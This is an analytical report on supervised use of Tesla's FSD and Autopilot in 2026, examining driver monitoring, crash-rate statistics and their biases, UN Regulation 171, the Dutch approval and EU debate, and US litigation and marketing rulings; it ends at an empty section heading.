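In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois pressed NHTSA about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026, CNA reported. His letter, addressed to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, concerned both Autopilot and FSD.

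NBC also found 13 cases in which California drivers were fined for this kind of behaviour, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian-language account of the investigation. Some owners defeat the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses, or by blocking its view with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. In a clear example of automation complacency, one California owner who admitted sleeping with FSD on said he or she did so because the system had improved.

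The videos suggest that a person can sometimes sleep, or appear to, without the car promptly stopping, but they can't show how common this is. Some might be staged, and 43 clips would be a tiny number in a fleet of millions. The clips also have the opposite bias from NHTSA's crash files, because most show trips on which the software apparently made no critical error while the driver slept.

Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's monitoring with the camera obstructed or with drivers in hats and sunglasses. He also asked what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a defect requiring a recall, and requested a written answer by 30 September, according to his office. Digital Trends reports that Tesla acknowledges in its manual that camera monitoring does not activate when the lens is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. NHTSA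 had already seen signs of this weakness in its own test with an obscured camera, more than two years before Krishnamoorthi's questions.

Tesla's messages to drivers also drew criticism. Electrek reported that the letter objected to an alert reading "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." A tired driver could easily take this as advice to let the car drive. NHTSA has raised a similar concern in writing, asking Tesla how promoting FSD to drowsy drivers fits with manuals that require them to be attentive. Tesla officially says that both systems need a fully attentive driver. But when someone asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

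### The Fairfield crash

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a patrol car on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. California Highway Patrol officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones while investigating a fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the Tesla entered the closure at freeway speed and seriously injured two officers sitting in the patrol car. Its 22-year-old driver, who had minor injuries, told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

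The scene closely resembles the crashes that led NHTSA to open its investigation in 2021. It also resembles a June 2024 crash in Fullerton, California, where a Tesla hit a police car at the scene of a fatal crash and an officer had to jump clear. The driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police did not confirm whether he meant Autopilot or FSD.

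The evidence that FSD was on in Fairfield is the driver's statement. According to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on*, the highway patrol has not said whether the system was engaged throughout. It also has not released the car's model or software version. A driver who has just injured two police officers has an obvious reason to say the automation was on. In the Katy crash four months earlier, the recorded data added a good deal to what the driver had told police.

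If the Fairfield driver's account is right, FSD drove into a marked closure while he was asleep, and the monitoring system did not stop the car. The full sequence of Autopilot warnings took at most about 45 seconds in the month-long study. FSD's current timing may differ, but a monitor that detected a sleeping driver ought to act within a minute or so. The driver may have only just dozed off, or the monitor may have failed to detect that he was asleep. If FSD was on, the car's logs should show which.

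## What crash rates show about supervised driving

NHTSA's recall files recorded crashes, but not the miles people drove without crashing. Tesla has both figures for FSD, and its crash rates are the most direct published test of whether supervised driving is safer than driving by hand.

In the twelve months covered by Tesla's latest safety report, cars in North America drove 9.48 billion miles on FSD and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives these figures in its French account of the October 2026 update. In February the rate was one per 5.3 million miles, from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

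| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle (Tesla's estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A collision is major if it triggers an airbag or another single-use restraint, and minor if it triggers none but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts every collision regardless of who caused it, and assigns it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision.

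Tesla advertises a ninefold gap in crash rates between FSD and the average US vehicle. The gap between FSD and a modern Tesla driven manually is about threefold, and Tesla calls comparisons within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid.

### Comparing FSD with the average American car

Factors other than FSD, such as vehicle age, explain much of the ninefold gap. Reuters reported in a May 2026 investigation that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8 years old. Newer cars of every make are more likely to have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so they should crash less often than the national average with or without driving automation.

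Tesla also compared different kinds of crash. Its own figure included only crashes in which an airbag fired, but the national figure included all crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to fire an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes, rather than the ten times claimed earlier. Benedetti warned that even this did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

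If the same correction applied to Tesla's current estimate, the average US vehicle would go about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, as far as a modern Tesla driven manually. That is hard to believe, because the average US vehicle is older. Tesla's crash count and the national one may still not be comparable, since Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, while the police never hear about some crashes. It seems safer to set the national average aside than to keep correcting it.

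Koopman (2025) argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the useful comparison is between driving with FSD on and with it off. On Tesla's highway figures at the time, this comparison reduced the claimed advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla's European dossier makes this comparison separately for each type of road. It covers January to October 2025 in North America.

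| Road | Major collisions per million miles on FSD | Driven by hand, with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector (busier local road) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% fewer |

Road type affects the comparison because highways have the fewest collisions per mile, and they made up 63 percent of FSD miles but only 46 percent of manual miles. With all roads combined, FSD has 61 percent fewer major collisions. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, FSD's miles would have produced about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49 percent fewer. The threefold gap in the latest public report is not adjusted for road type, so it probably overstates the difference too.

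A reduction of about half is still large, and with this many collisions it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is hard to tell how much of the reduction FSD caused.

Tesla says that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns or roadworks. It acknowledges that these factors could affect where and when drivers choose to use FSD, and describes its results as associations rather than estimates of causal effect.

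Suppose, for example, that a fifth of manual miles on some type of road are driven in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain at night, where the crash rate is six times the ordinary rate. If nobody used FSD in those conditions, its crash rate would be half that of manual driving even if it prevented no crashes. If 5 percent of FSD miles were in those conditions, its crash rate would still be about 38 percent lower. Selection would have to be quite strong to explain the whole observed difference, but it could easily explain a good part of it.

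There are reasons to expect some selection, with driver assistance used less in difficult conditions. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid it in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Koopman points to reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also hard on human drivers. When someone takes over before a difficult junction, the riskiest part of the trip counts as manual driving.

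Some selection effects may instead make FSD look worse than it is. Koopman also mentions anecdotal evidence that drunk people use FSD to get home, and tired people may do the same.

Crash rates can vary considerably with circumstances, even within one type of road. On European highways, Teslas driven manually with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, about the same rate as Teslas using FSD on North American highways. The difference between manual driving on the two continents was therefore about as large as the 45 percent difference between manual driving and FSD in North America. This doesn't mean FSD is useless, because North American manual driving is the fairer baseline for it, but differences in roads, traffic and drivers can easily produce a gap of that size by themselves.

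The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group appears to include every Tesla with active safety features, some of them much older. And people who pay for FSD may differ from other owners in age, income and where they live.

Tesla addressed the last two problems in a separate study of lane changes, where both groups came from Hardware 4 cars with FSD enabled. On highways it found 8 minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones. That is a 99 percent reduction, compared with 52 percent for minor collisions on highways generally. FSD may be especially good at changing lanes because its cameras cover the blind spot. But if a driver takes over halfway through a bad FSD lane change and then hits something, the collision could be counted in the manual group. Tesla does not explain how it classified such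 cases.

### Collisions that Tesla may not count

Critics suspect that Tesla undercounts crashes involving FSD, partly because it leaves out those that happen more than five seconds after FSD was last on. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation, uses a 30-second window. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so a longer window would probably include more crashes that FSD contributed to.

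The longer window would also include crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. A five-second window should catch most cases where a driver takes over too late, since in the emergency-scene crashes that NHTSA studied, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. It would miss a case where FSD puts the car in the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car crashes ten seconds later while the driver is trying to recover.

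Another reason is that Tesla relies on its cars to transmit collision data, which a car can't do if the crash destroys its communications. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the same concern with NHTSA in a letter, noting that Tesla itself lists cellular connectivity and damaged communication systems as limits on its data (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

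Manually driven Teslas can lose their connection too, so this bias should largely cancel out when Tesla compares its own cars with each other. The FSD crash rate would match the manual rate in the dossier only if Tesla had missed about 370 major FSD collisions in ten months, almost as many as it counted, without missing a similar share in manual driving. The five-second rule and lost telemetry together seem unlikely to hide that many. They matter more for the worst crashes, which are too few to affect the average much. Tesla publishes no separate fatality rate, so it is unclear whether the reduction in major collisions extends to deaths.

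Crash rates can't be calculated from federal Standing General Order data alone because, as Senator Markey's office points out, NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel. Tesla is also the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential. NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects and did not design it to compare companies. Senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions, along with the methods behind any public claim about safety.

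*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the federal data for January to September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Crashes off the highway had risen by 186 percent in a year and highway crashes by 160 percent. The post concludes that FSD is getting less safe. But the twelve-month mileage in Tesla's reports more than doubled between February and October, so mileage growth over a full year could account for most of the increase. The post also reports that city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles, which should have raised the overall collision rate, yet Tesla's published rate fell.

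The federal count doesn't appear to be more complete than Tesla's own. Tesla's total of 1,579 major collisions in twelve months is equivalent to about 1,180 in nine months. The two counts use different definitions and cover different countries, but the comparison doesn't suggest that Tesla publishes a lower number than it reports to the government.

### What insurance records add

Insurers can check Tesla's safety claims without relying on the company's collision counts. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the IIHS, analyses insurance claims by make and model. According to Koopman, the IIHS has concluded that features like FSD are conveniences rather than safety features, and its loss data show that Teslas have a lacklustre record on injury and medical claims.

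Insurance records are a useful check on the claim that Teslas are exceptionally safe cars, but a weak test of FSD, because they cover everything that happens to the car and most Tesla miles are still manual. In the dossier's North American data, FSD on Hardware 4 accounted for only 7 percent of the miles in cars with active safety features. If it halved major collisions on those miles, it would have reduced the total by less than 3 percent, which is too little to notice in a make's overall losses. To test FSD, insurers would have to compare claims per mile with it on and off, or at least compare similar owners who use it a lot with those who use it little.

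The insurer Zurich Australia now offers cheaper premiums to drivers who use FSD, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* (2026). The discount makes commercial sense if customers who use FSD make fewer or smaller claims, which could happen even if the software does nothing, because careful drivers may be more likely to use it. The discount therefore does not confirm that the software prevents claims, although the article treats it as confirmation. Marketing may also have played some part, since the programme is called InsureMyTesla.

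The Australian data suggest that FSD's advantage over manual driving varies by region. In Tesla's figures for Australia and New Zealand, cars on FSD had one collision per 1.78 million kilometres and manually driven cars had one per 1.07 million, a 40 percent lower rate for FSD. In the latest North American figures, with major and minor collisions combined, the rate was 62 percent lower. Neither comparison adjusts for road type.

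### No collisions in 793,000 miles

Tesla had no European FSD customers to study when it compiled the dossier, so it used its own engineering fleet. It reports more than 793,000 miles on FSD in eight European countries without a major or minor collision due to FSD's performance. Elsewhere in the dossier, the total is 993,940 miles.

A record of zero does not mean a rate of zero. If collisions happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is:

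P(no collisions) = e^(−r × n)

This probability falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. So after *n* miles without a collision, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is one collision per 264,000 miles for 793,000 miles of driving, and one per 331,000 miles for the larger total.

European customers driving by hand, in Teslas with active safety features, had a major or minor collision about once every 853,000 miles in 2025. At that rate, they would drive 793,000 miles without a collision about 39 percent of the time. Tesla's trained operators also drove nearly 2 million miles by hand in the same programme, to collect training data, and had no collisions in those miles either. The test therefore can't show whether FSD is better or worse than manual driving. Tesla would need about 10.5 million FSD miles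 without a major collision to show, with the same confidence, that FSD has fewer major collisions than European customers driving by hand.

Customers have since driven further than that. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese report on data Tesla released in July, gives 41.9 million kilometres (about 26 million miles) on European highways without a major collision. At the dossier's rate for manual driving, one would expect about three, and the chance of none would be roughly 5 percent. This is encouraging, but it can't support Tesla's claim that FSD is 8.5 times as safe there, since a single collision would have changed that figure a great deal. Off the highway there were six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres. If all six were major, the rate is about the same as the dossier's manual rate for such roads, although Tesla claims an advantage of 2.8 times. Tesla may have used a different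 baseline for the five countries involved.

A record of crashes "due to FSD's performance" also leaves out crashes that supervision failed to prevent if the company blames the driver for missing the system's error. According to Koopman, General Motors makes a similar claim for Super Cruise, reporting no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. He cautions that this claim does not cover all crashes.

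The European fleet used trained drivers, so its record is even less informative about the software. If those drivers missed 1 critical error in 100, the software could have made a critical error about every 2,600 miles without the collision rate exceeding the upper bound of one per 264,000 miles.

### Why one crash rate fits very different software

If none of these objections applied and FSD did have one major collision per 6 million miles under typical conditions, that would be a good result for the driver and software together, but it would show almost nothing about either one separately. Very different combinations of critical-error rate and miss probability give the same crash rate.

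Some collisions don't come from errors the driver missed. In more than 35 percent of the Autopilot crashes in Tesla's 2023 data, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind, according to InsideEVs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the following table counts every major collision as the result of a critical error that the driver missed. All three rows give one crash per 6 million miles today.

| Miles per critical error | Errors missed today | Miles per crash if drivers also ignore a tenth of errors | Miles per crash with no driver |
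|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 600 | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6 | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 5,500,000 | 3,000,000 |

In the top row, the software is poor and the drivers are excellent. A modest loss of attention makes crashes about 60 times as frequent, and removing the driver would be disastrous. In the bottom row, the software would crash less often, even unsupervised, than a modern Tesla driven by hand, at one major collision per 2 million miles. The driver adds relatively little, and a lapse in attention barely changes the crash rate.

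A carmaker that wants to relax supervision has to know how much of its safety record depends on the driver. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said the company would look closely at its safety statistics in the next month or two, "but we will allow you to text and drive, essentially", Reuters reported. Crash rates from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road can't show whether texting would be safe. If drivers are as attentive as Tesla claims, its crash rate is weaker evidence for letting them text, because their attention could be preventing more of the crashes.

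For the same reason, FSD's crash rate is a poor guide to how the software would perform as a robotaxi. Ten traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla is comparing human drivers with other humans who are using FSD. Waymo's robotaxis have no supervisor in the seat, so their crash rate measures how the automation performs without one. Waymo compares that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the kinds of roads its cars use. It claims 79 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. Koopman cites this figure and notes that Waymo's human benchmark is much more nuanced than Tesla's.

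Trends over time have the same ambiguity. From 2024 to 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell 40 to 43 percent on each type of non-highway road, though only the fall on urban collectors was statistically significant by itself. On highways the rate rose 17 percent, which could easily be chance. The improvement might come from fewer errors, more attentive drivers or a change in where people use the system.

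Tesla argues that FSD must be getting safer because collisions fell while drivers were also disengaging it less often. The argument is sensible, because collisions should have risen if drivers had merely stopped catching errors. However, Tesla gives no disengagement rates. It refers readers to its Study 4, which contains only the comparison of fatigue events.

### Counting the errors that drivers catch

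Crash rates, like NHTSA's crash files, don't include a count of the critical errors that drivers caught. Among the sources reviewed here, the closest measure comes from Tesla's fixed-route tests in European cities. A test failed if the safety driver had to disengage FSD to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

There were 2,267 failed tests, 846 of them at traffic lights. Multiplying the length of each route by the number of times Tesla drove it gives about 22,900 kilometres, or roughly one failed test every 10 kilometres. Some interventions may be counted more than once, for example as both an intersection failure and a traffic light failure, and Tesla deliberately chose difficult routes. Even so, drivers were correcting the software often.

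Tesla counted no safety-critical events in these tests, but the drivers had intervened in every failed test, so the count again reflects the driver and the software together. How often FSD made a critical error depends on how many of the failures would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. If it was 1 in 100, FSD made a critical error about every 630 miles on these routes, and if it was 1 in 10,000, about every 63,000 miles. Most of the failures may have been harmless, such as the 95 that involved using a bus lane.

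Tesla also has intervention data from its customers. Former employees told Reuters that two screens in the company's Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions, and one employee said the number "would go up and down like the stock market". Two former employees described clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. These accounts can't show how often this happens, but each clip shows a critical error that the crash rate doesn't count.

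The number of interventions doesn't measure how many crashes drivers prevent, because people also take over to change route, to park, or out of impatience. Tesla could replay a random sample of interventions in simulation without the driver's input, to estimate whether the car would have crashed in each case.

The same published crash rate could result from very different combinations of how often the software errs and how often drivers miss its errors. Suppose that 600 of the 1,579 major collisions in the latest report happened because the driver missed a critical software error. If the replays implied that drivers had caught another 599,400 such errors, the software would be making one every 15,800 miles and drivers would be missing 1 in 1,000. If drivers had caught only 2,400, the software would be making one every 3.2 million miles and drivers would be missing 1 in 5.

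The replays would be imperfect, since a simulated cyclist may not swerve as a real one would. Tesla would also have to look for uncorrected errors that ended harmlessly, perhaps because another driver braked. But even approximate figures would narrow the range greatly. Breaking them down by software version would also show whether drivers miss more errors as the software improves.

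## How approval rules and courts treat the supervising driver

In Europe, an authority must approve a car's driver assistance before anyone can use it on the road, so the authority has to decide by then how much to rely on the driver. In the United States, regulators and juries mostly consider that question after a crash. In both places, the people deciding don't know how often drivers catch the software's errors.

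### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", and openly relies on the driver. For instance, the regulation accepts that a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation. It also warns that drivers tend to supervise a better system less, and concedes that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind.

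The car must therefore monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's gaze. Above 10 km/h, the original text sets these time limits, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away:

| The car must, at the latest | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for hands or eyes | 5 s (10 s if the driver is looking at the road) | 5 s |
| Escalate, with sound or vibration | 15 s (20 s) | 8 s |
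| Tell the driver to take control | No separate limit | 13 s |
| Begin bringing itself to a stop | 25 s (30 s) | 18 s |

Autopilot's warnings were slower in the month-long study, where the silent first stage alone could last 15 seconds. A car at 100 km/h still travels 139 metres in the five seconds before the first eyes-on request, so these warnings mainly shorten long lapses in attention.

A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in principle alternate long looks at a phone with very short looks at the road. UNECE leaves manufacturers to decide how to deal with this. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road, whereas Tesla's study of lane changes counted a glance at the car's screen as a relevant check.

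The regulation also requires the system's actions to remain controllable, taking the driver's reaction time into account. An authority could use this requirement to refuse a system whose errors develop too fast for the driver to correct, however well it monitors the driver. But the requirement doesn't specify a reaction time, so its effect depends largely on what the manufacturer and the authority consider reasonable.

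The regulation sets stricter rules for manoeuvres, which it defines as leaving the lane or the direction of travel. The car may not start one while it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is giving a disengagement warning. If the car initiates a manoeuvre itself, it must give the driver enough notice to react, at least three seconds where possible. If the camera temporarily can't detect where the driver is looking, the car must stay in its lane.

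Under that definition, pulling away straight ahead through a red light is not a manoeuvre, so the rule against starting manoeuvres during a warning would not prevent that error. The general controllability requirement would still apply.

The original text left blank the detailed rules for hands-off driving and most of the rules for manoeuvres that the system starts. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 allow some systems to start manoeuvres or to skip requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel (United Nations, 2025). In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed further amendments that would allow systems to start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere (European Transport Safety Council, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026).

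Some governments were uneasy about the pace. At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the reply that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That reply did not address whether such evidence existed. Norway objected that combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

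### Tesla's exemption requests

Tesla applied for approval of FSD under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must prove that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. It does not have to prove that supervised driving is safer than manual driving.

In *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), two RDW officials explain why end-to-end networks are incompatible with approval rules. Engineers sometimes can't practically hold such a network to specific limits, and traditional tests suit it poorly because they assume that a system behaves the same way each time. Tesla makes a similar argument and adds that many of the rules prevent FSD from doing safe things it has learned from human drivers.

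This is a reasonable case for relaxing a rule about the exact path of a lane change, but a weaker one for relaxing a rule about the driver, because a carmaker can put a simple check outside the network that delays a lane change while a warning is on the screen. FSD already overrides its normal driving when it stops for an unresponsive driver.

Tesla made five requests, including higher limits on sideways acceleration and permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic. The requests most relevant to supervision concern the driver's hands and manoeuvres made while the driver is inattentive.

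Tesla wants to drop FSD's hands-on requests on all roads as long as the camera can monitor the driver. The Gothenburg experiment gives this some support, since drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle ahead about as often as those who didn't. But the drivers had several seconds to respond, and holding the wheel matters more when the car itself steers wrongly.

Suppose a car is 0.8 metres from the lane line and swerves towards it with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², normally the regulation's upper limit for lane keeping. It reaches the line in about 0.7 seconds. A driver holding the wheel feels it turn and may be able to resist at once. A driver with their hands in their lap has to see the swerve and then reach for the wheel, and will probably be too late. Withholding hands-on requests does little harm to how well drivers watch the road, but it can make them less likely to act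 in time.

Tesla also wants FSD to start manoeuvres regardless of what the driver monitor has detected, whereas Regulation 171 allows a manoeuvre only if there is some sign that the driver is ready. If the software misjudged a gap while an alert was prompting the driver to look up, the driver would have to look at the road, understand the situation and intervene, all after the error had begun.

Tesla supports this request mostly with averages, such as its low collision rate in lane changes and the small share of lane changes that follow a warning. But the exemption matters only for lane changes with an inattentive driver. Tesla counted roughly 12.8 million lane changes in North America that came within seven seconds after a warning, so it could compare their rates of emergency braking and collisions with those of other lane changes. Finding the same rates in both groups would support the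 request much better than the averages do, because it would suggest that the software was handling the lane changes after warnings without much help.

A rule against starting a manoeuvre does not require the car to abandon one already under way. Britain has proposed requiring manufacturers to describe what their systems do if the driver becomes disengaged during a manoeuvre, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

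### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, initially for the Netherlands only. RDW explained at the time that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them available to take over immediately, and that drivers remain responsible. Persistent inattention leads to warnings and then a temporary lockout. RDW has not said in its public explanations what it decided about starting manoeuvres during a warning.

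The authority had spent more than 18 months on the application. It made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. It compared FSD test vehicles with recent Teslas without FSD. Because of the exemptions, Tesla must for now report on the system monthly instead of annually.

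In April, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW said only that FSD was "at least as safe". The weaker claim is closer to what Article 39 requires.

ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) focused on the steps between monitoring and a successful intervention. The group asked how the car detects that the driver's hands are available, what happens if the driver is holding a phone, and how much hands-off driving slows reactions. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. RDW's June explanation gives the extent of its testing but no figures on these points. RDW says it can't always share details because manufacturers' information is commercially sensitive.

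RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres without any "relevant incidents". At the dossier's rate for Teslas driven by hand in Europe, one would expect about 17 major or minor collisions over that distance. Either FSD performed remarkably well or RDW's definition of "relevant incidents" excludes many collisions, such as those where another driver hit the Tesla. RDW didn't define the term in its statement, so it is hard to give the figure much weight.

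### How other European states responded

By late November 2026, eleven more EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries together have 28.6 percent of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4 percent. The responsible committee discussed the application in June and October without voting, and has scheduled a possible vote for 15 December.

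The best-known objections concern speed. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports that in July France's transport minister refused to allow FSD because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did. In September, France authorised road tests by its own testing organisation, UTAC. Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the option to exceed the speed limit.

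Countries that have approved FSD say that obeying the speed limit is the driver's responsibility. That is legally correct, but speed also affects whether the driver can intervene in time. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over and then brakes hard, the car takes about 49 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 76 metres from 70 km/h. If someone steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead, an attentive driver can therefore stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 70 km/h.

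In a compromise with Germany, Tesla limited how far the system can exceed the speed limit to 10 percent, down from as much as 50 percent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected. Germany now supports EU-wide approval, but France is unwilling to permit the current version. If the system is rejected in Brussels, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it would end after six months, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie.

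ETSC notes in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that an EU authorisation would oblige the European Commission to start adapting the underlying regulation to the new technology. Tesla's exemption could therefore become the starting point for the rules that apply to all manufacturers. ETSC wants a public debate first, and says Britain and Japan have called for a pause in the UN work until there is more experience with existing systems.

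### China and the United States

China began tightening its rules after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province in March 2025, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car had warned of an obstacle two to four seconds before the collision. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and not to test or change driver assistance in customers' cars through remote updates without approval.

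In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", China's term for Level 2. The draft required systems to monitor the driver's hands and gaze and to respond when the driver became disengaged. China is therefore moving towards the European approach, in which a car must meet technical requirements before sale.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no regulator approves a Level 2 system in advance. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot. Owners can therefore use a system for years before regulators establish that its safeguards are too weak. European authorities can test an update and refuse it. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, must consider how each software update affects the exemptions.

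The European approach also has a weakness, because test runs can show how a system behaves but not how owners will supervise it after six months. An authority needs good data from ordinary driving to learn that. The EU has no central agency like NHTSA to collect crash data and investigate crashes, and ETSC describes Europe as "driving blind" in this respect.

In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. By then, several European countries had approved the system for hands-off motorway driving.

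### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The impact killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

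McGee accepted that he was at fault and settled separately with the victims' side. The case against Tesla was about whether the company shared the blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers too weakly and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

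On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

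The jury could hold the driver mainly responsible and still find that the design had contributed, because fault in such a case can be divided between parties. Its percentages are a judgement about blame and don't measure how likely a better monitor would have been to prevent the crash. Other courts may decide differently. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and FSD now uses different software and stricter monitoring than Autopilot did in 2019.

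### The California ruling on Tesla's marketing

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its cars deceptively with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge considered that "Full Self-Driving Capability" could lead a reasonable buyer to believe, despite Tesla's disclaimers, that the car could travel safely without a human's constant attention.

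The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department dropped the threatened suspension. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding.

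The case matters for supervision because a manufacturer that relies on the driver also shapes what the driver expects to do. UN Regulation 171 likewise forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's capabilities. A new name may prevent some misplaced trust when the owner first uses the car, but it probably does little about trust built over months of good performance.

### Legal responsibility and the ability to prevent a crash

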